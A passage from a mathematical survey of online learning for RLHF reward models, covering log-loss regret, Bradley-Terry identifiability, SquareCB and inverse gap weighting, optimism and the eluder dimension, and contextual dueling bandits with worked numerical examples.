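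For p > 2, their upper bound is T^(1−1/p), with no matching lower bound. The new entropy is also not always informative. Jia and colleagues give an example without inputs where it is at least of order T, although the regret is of order √T. *Sequential Probability Assignment against Smoothed Adversaries with Unknown Base Measure* (Liu and Roy, 2026) uses a similar distance for log loss with smoothed inputs.

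### Gradient steps in practice

For the last layer of a network, the usual gradient steps on the log loss are online gradient descent on a linear reward. With 20 features, AIOLI's guarantee after a million comparisons is better than gradient descent's by 0.008 nats per comparison. With 4,000 features, gradient descent has the better guarantee for the first 3.7 billion comparisons, and AIOLI needs a matrix with 16 million entries. For all the weights of a 9-billion-parameter model, the matrix would have about 8 · 10^19 entries.

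Batching weakens the guarantee for gradient descent. Asghari and colleagues update after every 64 choices, so all 64 predictions in a batch use the same weights. Treating each batch as a single round means the gradient can be 64 times as long, but there are only T/64 rounds, so the regret bound grows by a factor of √64 = 8. With B = 5, the bound after a million choices rises from 0.01 to 0.08 nats per comparison. This worst case requires the gradients within each batch to point in the same direction.

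Gradient steps can also do much better than their guarantee. Shamir cites work by Bach and Moulines showing that gradient methods converge quickly if the average loss is clearly curved in every direction around the best weights. They lose this advantage when the loss is nearly flat in some direction, for instance because the two answers in almost every pair have the same value for some feature.

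## What does low regret say about the reward itself?

A reward model with low regret predicts comparisons almost as well as the best function in F, but that function may misrepresent what raters prefer. Even if it is accurate, a small error in a predicted probability can correspond to a large error in the reward.

### When no reward fits the preferences

Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three answers to the same prompt. The first group ranks them A > B > C, the second B > C > A, and the third C > A > B. Every rater is consistent, but a rater picked at random prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A with probability 2/3 each.

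No Bradley-Terry reward fits these preferences. A winning probability of 2/3 requires a reward difference of ln 2, or 0.69, so the three differences r(A) − r(B), r(B) − r(C) and r(C) − r(A) would have to add up to 2.08, but they add up to zero for any rewards.

If the three pairs arrive equally often, the best Bradley-Terry model gives all three answers the same reward. It has a loss of 0.693 nats per comparison, compared with 0.637 for the true probabilities. A learner that always predicts 1/2 therefore has a total expected regret of only about 0.9 nats on a long stream, although each of its probabilities is off by 1/6. Over 10,000 comparisons, its loss is 566 nats higher than that of the true probabilities, and the regret includes none of this excess.

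The fitted reward also depends on which pairs the raters see. If they see only the pairs A–B and B–C, rewards of 2 ln 2, ln 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit perfectly. These rewards imply that A beats C with probability 0.8, but the true probability is 1/3.

*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also studies a general preference model, which gives each pair its own winning probability and requires only that the probabilities of A beating B and of B beating A add up to 1. This model can represent the cycle, but it has no reward to recover, so the target becomes the equilibrium of a game between two language models.

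### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even if the Bradley-Terry model holds, comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt. A developer can use the rewards to pick the best answer to a prompt, but not to judge which of two prompts received the better answer. For the same reason, the comparisons don't justify using the same reward threshold for every prompt to decide which answers to show users.

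Adding a constant c to every reward does not change the best policy under the usual way of training a language model on the reward. This training penalizes departures from an initial model π_ref, and the best policy chooses answer a with probability proportional to π_ref(a) · exp(r(a)/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Adding c multiplies all these weights by exp(c/β), which cancels when they are normalized. In its analysis, *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* fixes the constant by subtracting the average reward of a chosen policy.

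A prompt can have more than one free constant. If raters compare A only with B, and C only with D, then adding 10 to the rewards of both A and B changes no observed probability. A single constant remains only when comparisons link all the answers, directly or through other answers.

### From regret to reward differences

Now assume that the Bradley-Terry model holds with a reward function f* in F. In round t, let z*_t be the true reward difference and p*_t = σ(z*_t) the true probability that the first answer wins. The learner predicts z_t and p_t = σ(z_t). Given the past and the pair, its expected log loss exceeds that of f* by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence

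KL(p*_t, p_t) = p*_t ln(p*_t / p_t) + (1 − p*_t) ln((1 − p*_t) / (1 − p_t)).

The sum of these divergences is in expectation at most the expected regret, because the best function in hindsight loses no more than f*. Pinsker's inequality states that KL(p*, p) ≥ 2(p* − p)². Hence

expected Σ_t (p_t − p*_t)² ≤ ½ · expected regret.

As under squared loss, low regret thus implies accurate probabilities on the inputs in the stream.

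To pass from probabilities to rewards, we divide by the slope of the logistic function. If all true and predicted differences lie between −S and S, the slope is at least s = σ(S)(1 − σ(S)), so an error of δ in the probability corresponds to an error of at most δ/s in the reward difference. This gives

expected Σ_t (z_t − z*_t)² ≤ expected regret / (2s²).

For S = 5, the slope falls to 0.0066 and the conversion factor 1/(2s²) is about 11,300.

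This factor is pessimistic because its two steps are never tight together. Pinsker's inequality is nearly exact for probabilities around 1/2, where the logistic function is steepest. Where the function is flattest, the inequality is very loose. A direct calculation avoids the problem. As a function of z, the KL divergence is the gap between ln(1 + e^z) and its tangent at z*, so by Taylor's theorem it is at least (s/2)(z − z*)². The conversion factor is then 2/s instead of 1/(2s²):

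| Largest difference S | Smallest slope s | Factor through Pinsker | Direct factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 13 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 245 | 44 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 11,300 | 301 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 243 million | 44,000 |

For example, with 20 features, reward differences up to 5 and a million comparisons, the Bayesian mixture has regret of at most 282 nats. Its root mean square error is then at most 0.012 in the winning probability and 0.29 in the reward difference. Gradient descent has regret of at most 5,000 nats, so its errors are at most 0.05 and 1.2.

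The mixture's predicted differences need not come from any single reward function. In the earlier example with equally likely weights of 0 and 5, suppose answers A, B and C have feature values 1, 0 and −1. The predicted difference is 1.08 for A over B and for B over C, but only 1.10 for A over C. A developer who needs one reward for each answer must extract it in a further step that the regret bound does not cover.

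The direct factor still grows like e^S, and this growth is unavoidable if the stream contains only lopsided pairs. One comparison provides on average 0.12 nats of evidence against a difference of 1 when the true difference is 0, but only 0.005 nats against a difference of 4 when the true difference is 5.

### The exponential factor in published bounds

Papers on preference learning usually write κ for 1/s, the reciprocal of the smallest slope. For a linear reward with d features, Li and colleagues bound the error of their estimator's weights by order √(κd), compared with κ√d in the standard analysis of maximum likelihood. Their regret bound for chosen answers is of order d√(κT), compared with dκ√T in an earlier bound by Saha. Both orders are smaller by a factor of √κ, which is about 12 when differences go up to 5, since κ is then about 150. Their experiments measure how often the reward model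 predicts the preferred answer, not the error in its rewards, so they do not test this improvement.

In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) also have the factor 1/s in their confidence bound for reward differences. They measure regret in winning probabilities, and in practice they replace the bound's theoretical width with an estimate from past comparisons.

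A second exponential factor comes from the policy. Wu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, so κ is only about 5, but the best policy can make an answer up to e^η times as likely as the initial model does, where η = 1/β. Their regret bound grows only like ln T, but for Bradley-Terry preferences it contains the factor η · e^(2η). *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes a complexity measure of the reward class from this bound and keeps the exponential factor. A wider reward range has the same effect on the policy as a larger η.

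A learner that can choose which answers to compare can avoid exponential growth in the variance. Suppose A exceeds E by 10. With n direct comparisons, the estimated difference has a variance of about 22,000/n. If three other answers divide the gap into four steps of 2.5, splitting the n comparisons evenly among the steps gives a variance of about 230/n. With steps of fixed size, the number of steps grows in proportion to the range, and the variance grows with the square of the range.

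Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, use this idea to find a good policy. Their method, SE-POPO, works in stages:

1. Fix a policy, the sampler, that supplies the second answer in every comparison.
2. Train a new policy to beat the sampler almost as often as the best policy would.
3. Make the new policy the sampler for the next stage.

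If the sampler is much worse than the best policy, each stage improves its reward by at least a constant. After about R_max stages, where R_max is the reward range, the sampler is good enough for comparisons with it to be informative. Chen and colleagues prove that the method finds a policy within ε of the best with on the order of d · R_max⁷/ε² comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

With other factors left out, the polynomial bound, R_max⁷, is larger than the exponential one, exp(R_max), when R_max is between 2 and 21. The proof assumes that winning probabilities are linear in known features, although Chen and colleagues outline an extension. They also compared two ways of choosing the second answer, in an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter language model and a learned preference model as the rater. After three iterations, the trained model beat the initial one in 91% of cases when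 both answers came from the current policy, and in 89% when the second came from the initial model. The difference is in the predicted direction but small.

Two other papers avoid the exponential factor. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* proves a regret bound polynomial in the reward range when there are no prompts and the set of answers is finite. In *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026) claim a bound for general reward classes without the unfavourable dependence on κ. They conclude that preferences are statistically as efficient as direct observations of the reward.

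Li and colleagues, by contrast, believe that √κ is necessary in their setting because they measure the shortfall in reward rather than winning probability. The results of Chen and colleagues rest on different assumptions, so they do not settle whether √κ is necessary there. Their guarantee also concerns the quality of a policy, which can be nearly optimal even if the reward model leaves open whether a terrible answer is worse by 5 or by 10.

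### Counting large errors

The bound on total squared error again limits the number of large errors. If the regret is at most 100 nats, the squared errors in the winning probabilities add up to at most 50 on average. An error of 0.2 or more contributes at least 0.04 to that total, so such errors occur in at most 50/0.04 = 1,250 rounds on average, however long the stream.

If at least 70% of raters would choose A but the model favours B, the model's probability is off by more than 0.2. The model therefore makes this ranking mistake in at most 1,250 rounds on average, whatever the reward range. The guarantee is much weaker for reward differences. If they range up to 5, the squared errors may total 30,000, so the model's estimate of the difference could be off by 1 or more in as many as 30,000 rounds.

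Log loss also gives a count that holds with high probability. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Σ_t (p_t − p*_t)² ≤ regret + 2 ln(1/δ).

The proof takes the square root of the ratio between the learner's likelihood and that of f*, divides it in each round by its expected value, and applies Markov's inequality to the result. For regret of 100 nats and δ = 0.05, large errors occur in at most about 2,650 rounds.

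### Answers that a policy selects

Training on a reward model pushes a policy towards answers with a high predicted reward, including answers that the model overrates. A small average error on a fixed test set gives little protection, because the policy can move to answers that are rare in the test set. The online bound covers these answers because it allows each input to depend on the whole past. When a rater compares an overrated answer from the policy with another answer, any error in the predicted probability counts towards the total of 50. The policy can keep producing new overrated answers, but at most 1,250 of the resulting comparisons can have an error of 0.2 or more.

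Answers without feedback have no such guarantee. In the Google DeepMind system, raters compare two of the sixteen answers to each prompt. If the pair is random and the model fixes its predictions beforehand, the expected squared error on the rated pair equals the average over all 120 pairs. But one pair, such as the two highest-rated answers, may matter most for the policy. The total squared error on that pair can be 120 times the average over all pairs, which allows large errors in 150,000 rounds instead of 1,250. If users choose which answers to rate, even this weaker guarantee disappears.

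Underrated answers are a particular problem because the policy tends not to produce them, so raters have no chance to correct the model. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* gives an example of three answers with true rewards 1, 0 and 0. An earlier exploration method, VPO, draws both answers in each comparison from its current policy. With probability at least 16%, it keeps comparing the two bad answers, and the policy falls short of the best policy by at least ½ for up to ½ · exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest reward the model allows. For r_max/β = 10, that is about 11,000 rounds. A reward model can predict every comparison between the two bad answers perfectly, and so have no regret, while its reward for the good answer is arbitrarily wrong.

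Perfect prediction determines the reward only on answers that the data can include. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that a reward function with the same expected loss as the true one is guaranteed to agree with it only on answers that the initial language model can produce. In practice, an answer that the model produces very rarely is nearly the same as one it can never produce. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) cites worst cases in which any learner needs a number of comparisons exponential in 1/β, because the initial model almost never produces the best answer.

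### From a stream of models to one model

An online learner produces a new reward function in every round, but a developer may want to deploy just one. If the comparisons are independent draws from a single distribution, *online-to-batch conversion* supplies one with a guarantee. Let r_t be the function that a proper learner uses in round t, and L(r) the expected log loss of r on a fresh comparison. The learner fixes r_t before comparison t arrives, so the expected loss in that round is L(r_t). Averaging over rounds gives

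average over t of expected L(r_t) ≤ min over f in F of L(f) + expected regret / T.

A function drawn at random from r_1, …, r_T therefore has a small expected loss. The averaged reward (r_1 + … + r_T)/T is at least as good, because log loss is convex in the reward difference. For gradient descent with reward differences up to 5 and a million comparisons, the loss of the averaged weights is within 0.005 nats of the best in expectation.

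Averaging the weights of neural networks does not average their rewards, so the guarantee requires keeping all T networks or drawing one at random. Li and colleagues average the past weight vectors of a linear reward, while Chen and colleagues return a uniform mixture of past policies.

The conversion is useful even if no function in F is correct. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) proves for bounded convex classes that a small excess log loss implies reward differences close to those of the function in the class that best fits the distribution of comparisons in the data. In the example with three groups of raters, an averaged model trained only on A–B and B–C approaches the rewards 2 ln 2, ln 2 and 0, up to a constant, and remains wrong about A versus C.

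The guarantee does not necessarily hold for the last model, because that model contributes only one term to the sum. For example, a learner with low regret could have all its rankings reversed in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on. Over a million rounds, this affects 1,000 predictions. With differences up to 5, it adds at most about 5,000 nats to the regret, which is no more than the bound for gradient descent. But the last model ranks every pair the wrong way round, because a million is a square number. Ordinary algorithms don't behave this way, but a guarantee for their last model requires a separate proof.

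Independence is the harder condition to meet in online RLHF, where the answers change with the policy. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2026) allows the distribution in each round to depend on the past. It also distinguishes a model's risk before it is updated on a round's data from its risk afterward. Regret concerns the model before the update, on that round's distribution.

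Averaging can therefore do harm when the distribution shifts. Suppose the policy writes short answers in the first half of the stream and long ones in the second. Every model may predict the comparisons in its own round well, but half of the models in the average were trained only on short answers.

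## How does a regression bound become a guarantee about chosen actions?

If a reward model underestimates an answer and raters never see that answer, their ratings cannot correct the error. Suppose answers A and B to a frequent prompt have true mean ratings of 0.6 and 0.9, but the reward model predicts 0.6 and 0.3. A system that always shows the answer with the highest predicted reward shows A every time and loses 0.3 in mean rating each time the prompt appears. To discover such errors, the system must sometimes show answers with lower predicted rewards.

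### Contextual bandits

The standard model of this problem is the *contextual bandit*. Each round has three steps:

1. A context x_t arrives, for example a prompt with K candidate answers.
2. The system chooses an action a_t, which is one of the K answers.
3. A rater returns a rating y_t between 0 and 1 for the chosen answer only.

Candidate reward functions now have the form f(x, a). The feedback must be realizable in the mean, so some f* in F gives the mean rating of every action in every context. The *action regret* is

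Σ_t [ max over a of f*(x_t, a) − f*(x_t, a_t) ].

Foster and Rakhlin let an adversary choose each context with full knowledge of the past, but they require the noise in the ratings to average to zero around f*. An adversary that could also bias the ratings could make the best action indistinguishable from the others.

An *online regression oracle* is an online predictor of ratings whose squared-loss regret relative to F is at most a known number R. For example, exponential weights over N functions has R = 2 ln N. Even if the contexts are independent, the bound must hold for inputs that depend on the past, because the system's earlier predictions influence which actions it tries.

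### SquareCB

Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm, SquareCB, turns any such oracle into a rule for choosing actions. In each round it does the following:

1. Ask the oracle for a predicted score ŷ_a for each of the K actions.
2. Find the action b with the highest score.
3. Give every other action the probability p_a = 1 / (K + γ(ŷ_b − ŷ_a)), and give b the remaining probability.
4. Draw a_t from these probabilities and observe its rating.
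5. Update the oracle with the context, the chosen action and the rating.

Step 3 is called *inverse gap weighting*. Abe and Long introduced it in 1999 for linear rewards. The learning rate γ controls how strongly the algorithm favours the action with the highest score. For three answers with predicted scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the probabilities are:

| γ | Score 0.8 | Score 0.7 | Score 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
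| 10 | 0.607 | 0.250 | 0.143 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 1,000 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.002 |

At γ = 100, for example, the second answer gets 1/(3 + 10) and the third gets 1/(3 + 40).

A simpler method, ε-greedy, picks an action uniformly at random in a fixed share ε of rounds and the highest-scoring action in the rest. It explores clearly bad actions as often as close competitors. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* bounds its regret by order (KR)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), compared with √(KTR) for SquareCB. With four actions, R = 13.8 and a million rounds, the bounds are about 38,000 and 7,400, ignoring constants. The monograph lists deployments of SquareCB or its weighting rule at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

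### Trading regret against prediction error

The analysis rests on an inequality for a single round. Write f_a for the true mean rating of action a, and a* for the best action. For any predictions and any true means,

Σ_a p_a (f_{a*} − f_a) ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) · Σ_a p_a (ŷ_a − f_a)².

The left side is the expected action regret in the round. The sum on the right is the expected squared error on the action the system draws, and the oracle keeps this error small.

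To prove the inequality, write u_a = ŷ_b − ŷ_a for the predicted gap and e_a = ŷ_a − f_a for the prediction error. Rearranging the left side gives

Σ_a p_a u_a + Σ_{a≠a*} p_a e_a − (1 − p_{a*}) e_{a*} − u_{a*}.

The first three terms have simple bounds:

- **The cost of exploring.** Each action other than b contributes u_a/(K + γu_a), which is less than 1/γ. The first sum is therefore at most (K − 1)/γ.
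- **Errors on the other actions.** The expression e − (γ/4)e² never exceeds 1/γ. After subtracting the squared errors, the second sum is at most (1 − p_{a*})/γ.
- **The error on the best action.** In the same way, the third term is at most (1 − p_{a*})²/(γp_{a*}) after subtracting (γ/4) · p_{a*} e_{a*}².

The last two bounds add up to (1/p_{a*} − 1)/γ. If the best action is not b, then 1/p_{a*} = K + γu_{a*}, so this sum equals (K − 1)/γ + u_{a*}, and the final term −u_{a*} cancels the u_{a*}, leaving (K − 1)/γ. If the best action is b, the gap u_{a*} is zero and p_{a*} is at least 1/K, so the sum is at most (K − 1)/γ. The total is 2(K − 1)/γ, slightly less than the stated 2K/γ.

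The cancellation explains why the probability of choosing an action should be inversely proportional to its gap. The system rarely tries an action that looks much worse, so it seldom observes an error there. But such an action can only be the best if its prediction is wrong by a large amount, so the squared error is large when the system does try it. In the opening example with γ = 100, the system shows B with probability 1/32. The expected regret in the round is 0.29, and the right side of the inequality is 0.04 + 0.28 = 0.32, most of it from the error on B.

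The inequality does not involve F, and it holds even if the true means change arbitrarily between rounds. Only the oracle has to generalize from one prompt to another.

### From one round to the whole stream

Under realizability in the mean, the squared errors on the chosen actions add up to at most R in expectation. Summing the inequality over T rounds therefore gives

expected action regret ≤ 2KT/γ + γR/4.

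A small γ makes the first term large because the system explores too much, while a large γ makes the second term large because the system relies too heavily on its predictions. The best choice, γ = √(8KT/R), gives a bound of √(2KTR). Dividing by T gives a per-round bound of √(2K) times √(R/T), where √(R/T) is the bound on the root mean square prediction error.

For a bound that holds with high probability, Foster and Rakhlin replace R by 2R + 16 ln(2/δ) in the sum of squared errors and add √(2T ln(2/δ)) for luck in the draws. With γ = √(KT/(R + ln(2/δ))), they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

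action regret ≤ 4√(KTR) + 8√(KT ln(2/δ)).

With K = 4, 1,000 candidate functions, R = 2 ln 1,000 = 13.8, δ = 0.05 and T = 10,000, γ is about 48 and the two terms of the bound are 2,970 and 3,070. The bound is therefore about 0.60 per round, which is hardly informative, because choosing among four answers at random loses at most 0.75 per round on average. At a million rounds, the bound falls to 0.06 per round.

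Much of this comes from loose constants. Summing the proof's terms before the final simplification gives 0.30 and 0.03 per round, and the bound on expected regret is 0.11 and 0.011.

With a finite class, the total prediction error stays bounded no matter how long the stream is, but the action regret still grows like √T, and no algorithm can avoid this in general. It takes about 1/Δ² trials to tell apart two actions whose mean ratings differ by Δ, so with K actions and T rounds, differences of order √(K/T) remain undetectable. This forces regret of order √(KT) even if there is only one context.

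Foster and Rakhlin show that, for general classes, regret is not guaranteed to be much lower when the best action is always much better than the others. For every T, they construct a class of at most √(2T) functions with two actions, noiseless ratings and a gap of more than ¼ between the actions in every context. Any algorithm can still have expected regret of √T/16 on this class.

### Rates for infinite classes

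Suppose the sequential entropy of F at scale β grows like β^(−p). For p < 2, the best oracle has R of order T^(p/(p+2)), and substituting this into √(KTR) gives action regret of order

√K · T^((p+1)/(p+2)).

For p > 2, the oracle's regret is of order T^(1−1/p), and the action regret bound becomes √K · T^(1−1/(2p)). Leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor for K:

| Sequential entropy | Oracle regret | Action regret, adversarial contexts | Optimal rate, independent contexts |
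|---|---|---|---|
| finite | constant | √T | √T |
| 1/β | T^(1/3) | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| 1/β² | √T | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) |
| 1/β⁴ | T^(3/4) | T^(7/8) | T^(5/6) |

The last column assumes that the entropy for independent data grows at the same rate as the sequential entropy. Foster and Rakhlin prove the lower bound by combining many small bandit problems. A class with entropy α^(−p) can shatter about α^(−p) contexts at scale α. In each context, one action has mean rating ½ and the other is better or worse by about α, independently of the other contexts. The system needs about 1/α² trials per context to learn which action is better, or about α^(−p−2) rounds in all. With α = T^(−1/(p+2)), T rounds are too few to do this, and the system loses a constant fraction of αT.

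For independent contexts and classes with a separate function for each action, SquareCB with a suitable oracle achieves the best possible power of T in its regret bound. The lower bound holds for a slightly modified class with the same entropy growth, not for every class. Foster and Rakhlin leave the best dependence on K open. With adversarial contexts, their guarantee matches this rate only up to p = 2.

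For a linear reward, the choice of oracle depends on the number of features, as it did for prediction. With four actions, a million rounds and 20 features, the Vovk-Azoury-Warmuth forecaster has R = 217, which gives an expected action regret of at most 0.04 per round. Online gradient descent has R = 1,000, which gives a bound of 0.09. With 2,000 features, the forecaster's bound rises to 0.31, while the bound for gradient descent is still 0.09.

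### When no candidate gives the true mean

Suppose the best function in F differs from the true means by up to ε. The bound on the expected sum of squared errors then rises to R + ε²T, and the bound on expected action regret rises by ε√(2K) per round. For K = 4 and ε = 0.05, this increase is 0.14, which is 13 times the guarantee for a correct class after a million rounds. More feedback does not reduce the increase.

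This calculation assumes that the developer knows ε and lowers γ accordingly. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) removes this assumption by running several copies of the algorithm with different settings and learning which copy to follow. It also defines ε less strictly, as the root mean square error over the contexts that occur rather than the largest error on any context.

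### Optimism and the eluder dimension

Many earlier algorithms explore by *optimism*. They keep all functions that fit the past ratings about as well as the best one, and choose the action with the highest predicted reward under any of them. The action either earns a high reward or receives a low rating that rules out some of the functions.

For general classes, optimism can lead to far too much exploration. An example from the monograph has N contexts and two actions. The first action always has reward ½ and the second always has reward 0. F contains this true function and, for each context, one alternative that differs from it only in that context, where it gives the first action 0 and the second action 1. Whenever a new context arrives, its alternative still fits all past data, so an optimistic system tries the second action and loses ½. If a million different contexts arrive, it loses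 500,000 in total, whereas the bound on SquareCB's expected regret is about 10,500.

Optimism works if ratings in some contexts provide enough information about ratings in others. The *eluder dimension* of F at scale ε measures this. It is the length of the longest sequence of inputs in which the values of f* at earlier inputs never closely determine its value at the next. Precisely, for some fixed ε′ ≥ ε, at every input in the sequence some function in F differs from f* by more than ε′, although its squared differences from f* over all earlier inputs add up to at most ε′². Optimistic algorithms have regret of order √(eluder dimension · T ln N) for a class of N functions.

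The eluder dimension is of order d ln(1/ε) for linear functions of d features, but it is at least N in the example and exponential in d for a single ReLU unit with d inputs. Such a unit is still easy to learn, even from noisy ratings. Foster and Rakhlin show that, with noisy ratings, a version of the simple update rule used for exact labels has a total squared estimation error of order √T for any number of inputs, which gives SquareCB regret of order √K · T^(3/4).

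Optimism has advantages for simpler classes. For linear rewards, its regret can grow only logarithmically with T when the best action beats the others by a clear margin. The regret of some optimistic algorithms also depends on ln K instead of √K, provided the contexts do not react to the system's choices.

### Refitting on stored data

Most developers train reward models by fitting them to a stored dataset. This kind of fitting procedure, called an *offline regression oracle*, guarantees a small average error on new data from the same distribution as the training data, but not on an adversarial stream.

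*Bypassing the Monster* shows that an offline oracle suffices if the contexts are independent draws from one distribution. The algorithm divides the stream into periods of doubling length. It fits a new reward function at the start of each period and uses it with inverse gap weighting until the period ends. A million rounds require only about 20 fits, and the regret is still of order √(KT ln N) for a class of N functions.

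The proof is harder than for SquareCB because each new reward function changes how often the system chooses each action, so the guarantee must cover action frequencies that differ from those in the training data. The paper solves this by viewing the algorithm as a probability distribution over all possible policies, which the algorithm never actually computes. It then shows that this distribution always puts enough weight on the policies that matter.

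In online RLHF, the K candidates are part of the context and change as the language model changes, so SquareCB's guarantee applies but the offline guarantee does not.

### Log loss when the best action rarely fails

An oracle that minimizes log loss also works with SquareCB. Suppose raters approve or reject each answer. With 1,000 candidate functions, the log-loss regret is at most ln 1,000 = 6.9, so by Pinsker's inequality the squared errors in the approval probabilities total at most 3.5 in expectation. This is a quarter of the 13.8 bound under squared loss. The bound on expected action regret grows with the square root of this total, so it falls by half.

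Foster and Krishnamurthy obtained a larger improvement in 2021 by changing the weights as well. Let ŷ_a now be the predicted probability that the rater rejects answer a, and let b be the answer with the lowest such probability. Every other answer gets

p_a = ŷ_b / (Kŷ_b + γ(ŷ_a − ŷ_b)).

Suppose there are three answers, γ = 100, and the predicted rejection rates are 0.01 for the best answer and 0.11 for a competitor. The competitor is then chosen with probability 0.001, compared with 0.077 under SquareCB. This small amount of exploration is enough because a very good answer is rarely rejected, so even a few rejections show that its predicted rejection rate was too low.

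This rule benefits from the heavier penalty that log loss puts on errors near zero. If the true rejection rate is f_a, the KL divergence is at least half of

(ŷ_a − f_a)² / (ŷ_a + f_a).

For a prediction of 0.02 and a true rate of 0.01, this expression is 0.0033, compared with a squared error of 0.0001. Using it in place of the squared error in the per-round inequality, one can replace the exploration cost of order K/γ by K/γ times the system's own expected rejection rate. The resulting regret is of order

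√(K · L* · R) + KR,

where L* is the expected number of rejections under the best policy and R is the log-loss regret. The monograph lists such *first-order* bounds among the refinements of SquareCB. If the best policy has a rejection rate of 1% over a million rounds, L* is 10,000. With K = 4 and R = 6.9, the bound is about 550, compared with about 5,300 for √(KTR), leaving out constants in both. If half of even the best answers meet with rejection, the two bounds are of similar size.

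### When the actions are whole texts

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can generate about 10^470 different texts of 100 tokens. If each text is a separate action, a bound that grows like √K, where K is the number of actions, is useless.

Some dependence on K is unavoidable unless different actions share information. In the monograph's example, one action has reward 1 and all others have reward ½. The class contains one function for each possible position of the best action, so ln N is only ln K. But rating any other action only rules out that action, so the system must try about half of all actions on average to find the best one.

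The simplest remedy is to have the language model generate a short list of candidate answers. With sixteen candidates, R = 13.8 and a million rounds, the expected action regret is at most 0.021 per round. This regret is relative to the best of the sixteen candidates in each round, so it does not include the loss from a list that contains no good answer.

A second approach assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d features of the answer, where the weights may depend on the prompt in any way. The inverse gap weights solve an optimization problem that suggests how to extend them: up to a slightly different normalization, they maximize

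Σ_a p_a ŷ_a + (1/γ) Σ_a ln p_a.

The logarithms keep every action's probability above zero. For large action sets, it is enough to explore every direction in the feature space, so Foster and colleagues replace the sum of logarithms with the log determinant of Σ_a p_a a aᵀ, where a is an action's feature vector. If every action has its own feature, this determinant is the product of the probabilities, and the new rule reduces to the original. The new rule has regret of order √(dTR ln T) + ε√d · T, where the number of features d replaces the number of actions K. The second term limits the rule's use when there are many features. Ignoring constants, an error of ε = 0.01 adds 0.04 to the regret per round with 20 features and 0.63 with 4,000.

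In each round, their algorithm still needs time proportional to the number of available actions. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) gives algorithms for linear structure whose regret and running time don't depend on this number, and tests them on datasets with millions of actions. These algorithms rely on a fast search for the action with the highest predicted reward, which is feasible for a product catalogue but hard when the actions are texts.

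When no structure is assumed, Zhu compares the system with the best policy that makes no action more than 1/h times as likely as a fixed base distribution does, instead of with the single best action. In the regret bound, 1/h replaces K. For texts, the initial language model is a natural base distribution. With h = 1/16, the benchmark policy can produce any given answer at most sixteen times as often as the initial model does. An excellent answer that the initial model produces once in a billion attempts adds almost nothing to this benchmark, so the system can miss it without noticeable regret.

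## Does the reduction still work when only comparisons are seen?

SquareCB learns from a rating of the one answer it shows. If raters only compare answers, the system has to show two, and it learns only which one the rater preferred. *Efficient and Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits under Realizability* (Saha and Krishnamurthy, 2021) proves that an online regression oracle is still enough, but the rule that turns predictions into choices has to change.

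### Duels without a best answer

In a *contextual dueling bandit*, each round brings a prompt x_t with K candidate answers. The system chooses two of them, a_t and b_t, and may choose the same one twice. The feedback is +1 if a_t wins and −1 if b_t wins. For each prompt x, the mean feedback for all pairs forms a K × K *preference matrix* with entries

f*(x)[a, b] = 2 · P(a beats b) − 1.

Functions in F now map a prompt to a preference matrix. Its entries lie between −1 and 1, its diagonal is zero, and swapping a and b reverses the sign. The feedback is realizable in the mean if f* belongs to F. The preferences need not come from a reward.

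Without a reward, there may be no best answer. In the earlier cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A with probability 2/3 each, so every answer trails another by 1/3. Saha and Krishnamurthy therefore use *best-response regret*, which compares the system with an opponent who knows f* and the system's probabilities:

Σ_t max over a of ½ · E[ f*(x_t)[a, a_t] + f*(x_t)[a, b_t] ],

where E averages over the system's random draws. A regret of 0.1 per round means that the opponent's answer would beat a random one of the two shown answers 55% of the time.

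If the system always shows A and B in the cycle, the opponent picks A, which ties with itself and leads B by 1/3, so the regret is 1/6 per round. If the system shows A twice, the opponent picks C and the regret is 1/3. But if the system draws both answers uniformly from the three, no opponent has a lead on average, and the regret is zero. By the minimax theorem, every preference matrix has a distribution against which no opponent has a lead on average. The system must randomize, and the opponent must choose before seeing the draws, because an opponent who saw them first would gain at least 1/6 per round in the cycle.

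### MinMaxDB

A duel between a and b provides information about the entry for that pair, but the regret depends on how the opponent's answer would do against a and b, and the system may never have shown that answer. Saha and Krishnamurthy's algorithm, MinMaxDB, makes sure that it shows every potentially strong opponent often enough. In each round it does the following:

1. Ask the oracle for a predicted matrix Ŷ with an entry for every pair.
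2. Find probabilities p over the K answers such that, for every answer i,
 Σ_b Ŷ[i, b] p(b) + 2/(γ p(i)) ≤ 5K/γ.
3. Draw a_t and b_t independently from p and show them.
4. Update the oracle with the winner.

The first term in step 2 is the predicted lead of answer i over a random draw from p. If this lead is large, the second term must be small, so i must have a high probability under p. Finding p is a convex problem with K unknowns, solvable in time polynomial in K.

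For any true matrix f and any opponent's answer i, the condition implies

Σ_b p(b) f[i, b] ≤ 5K/γ + (γ/4) · Σ_{a,b} p(a) p(b) (Ŷ[a, b] − f[a, b])².

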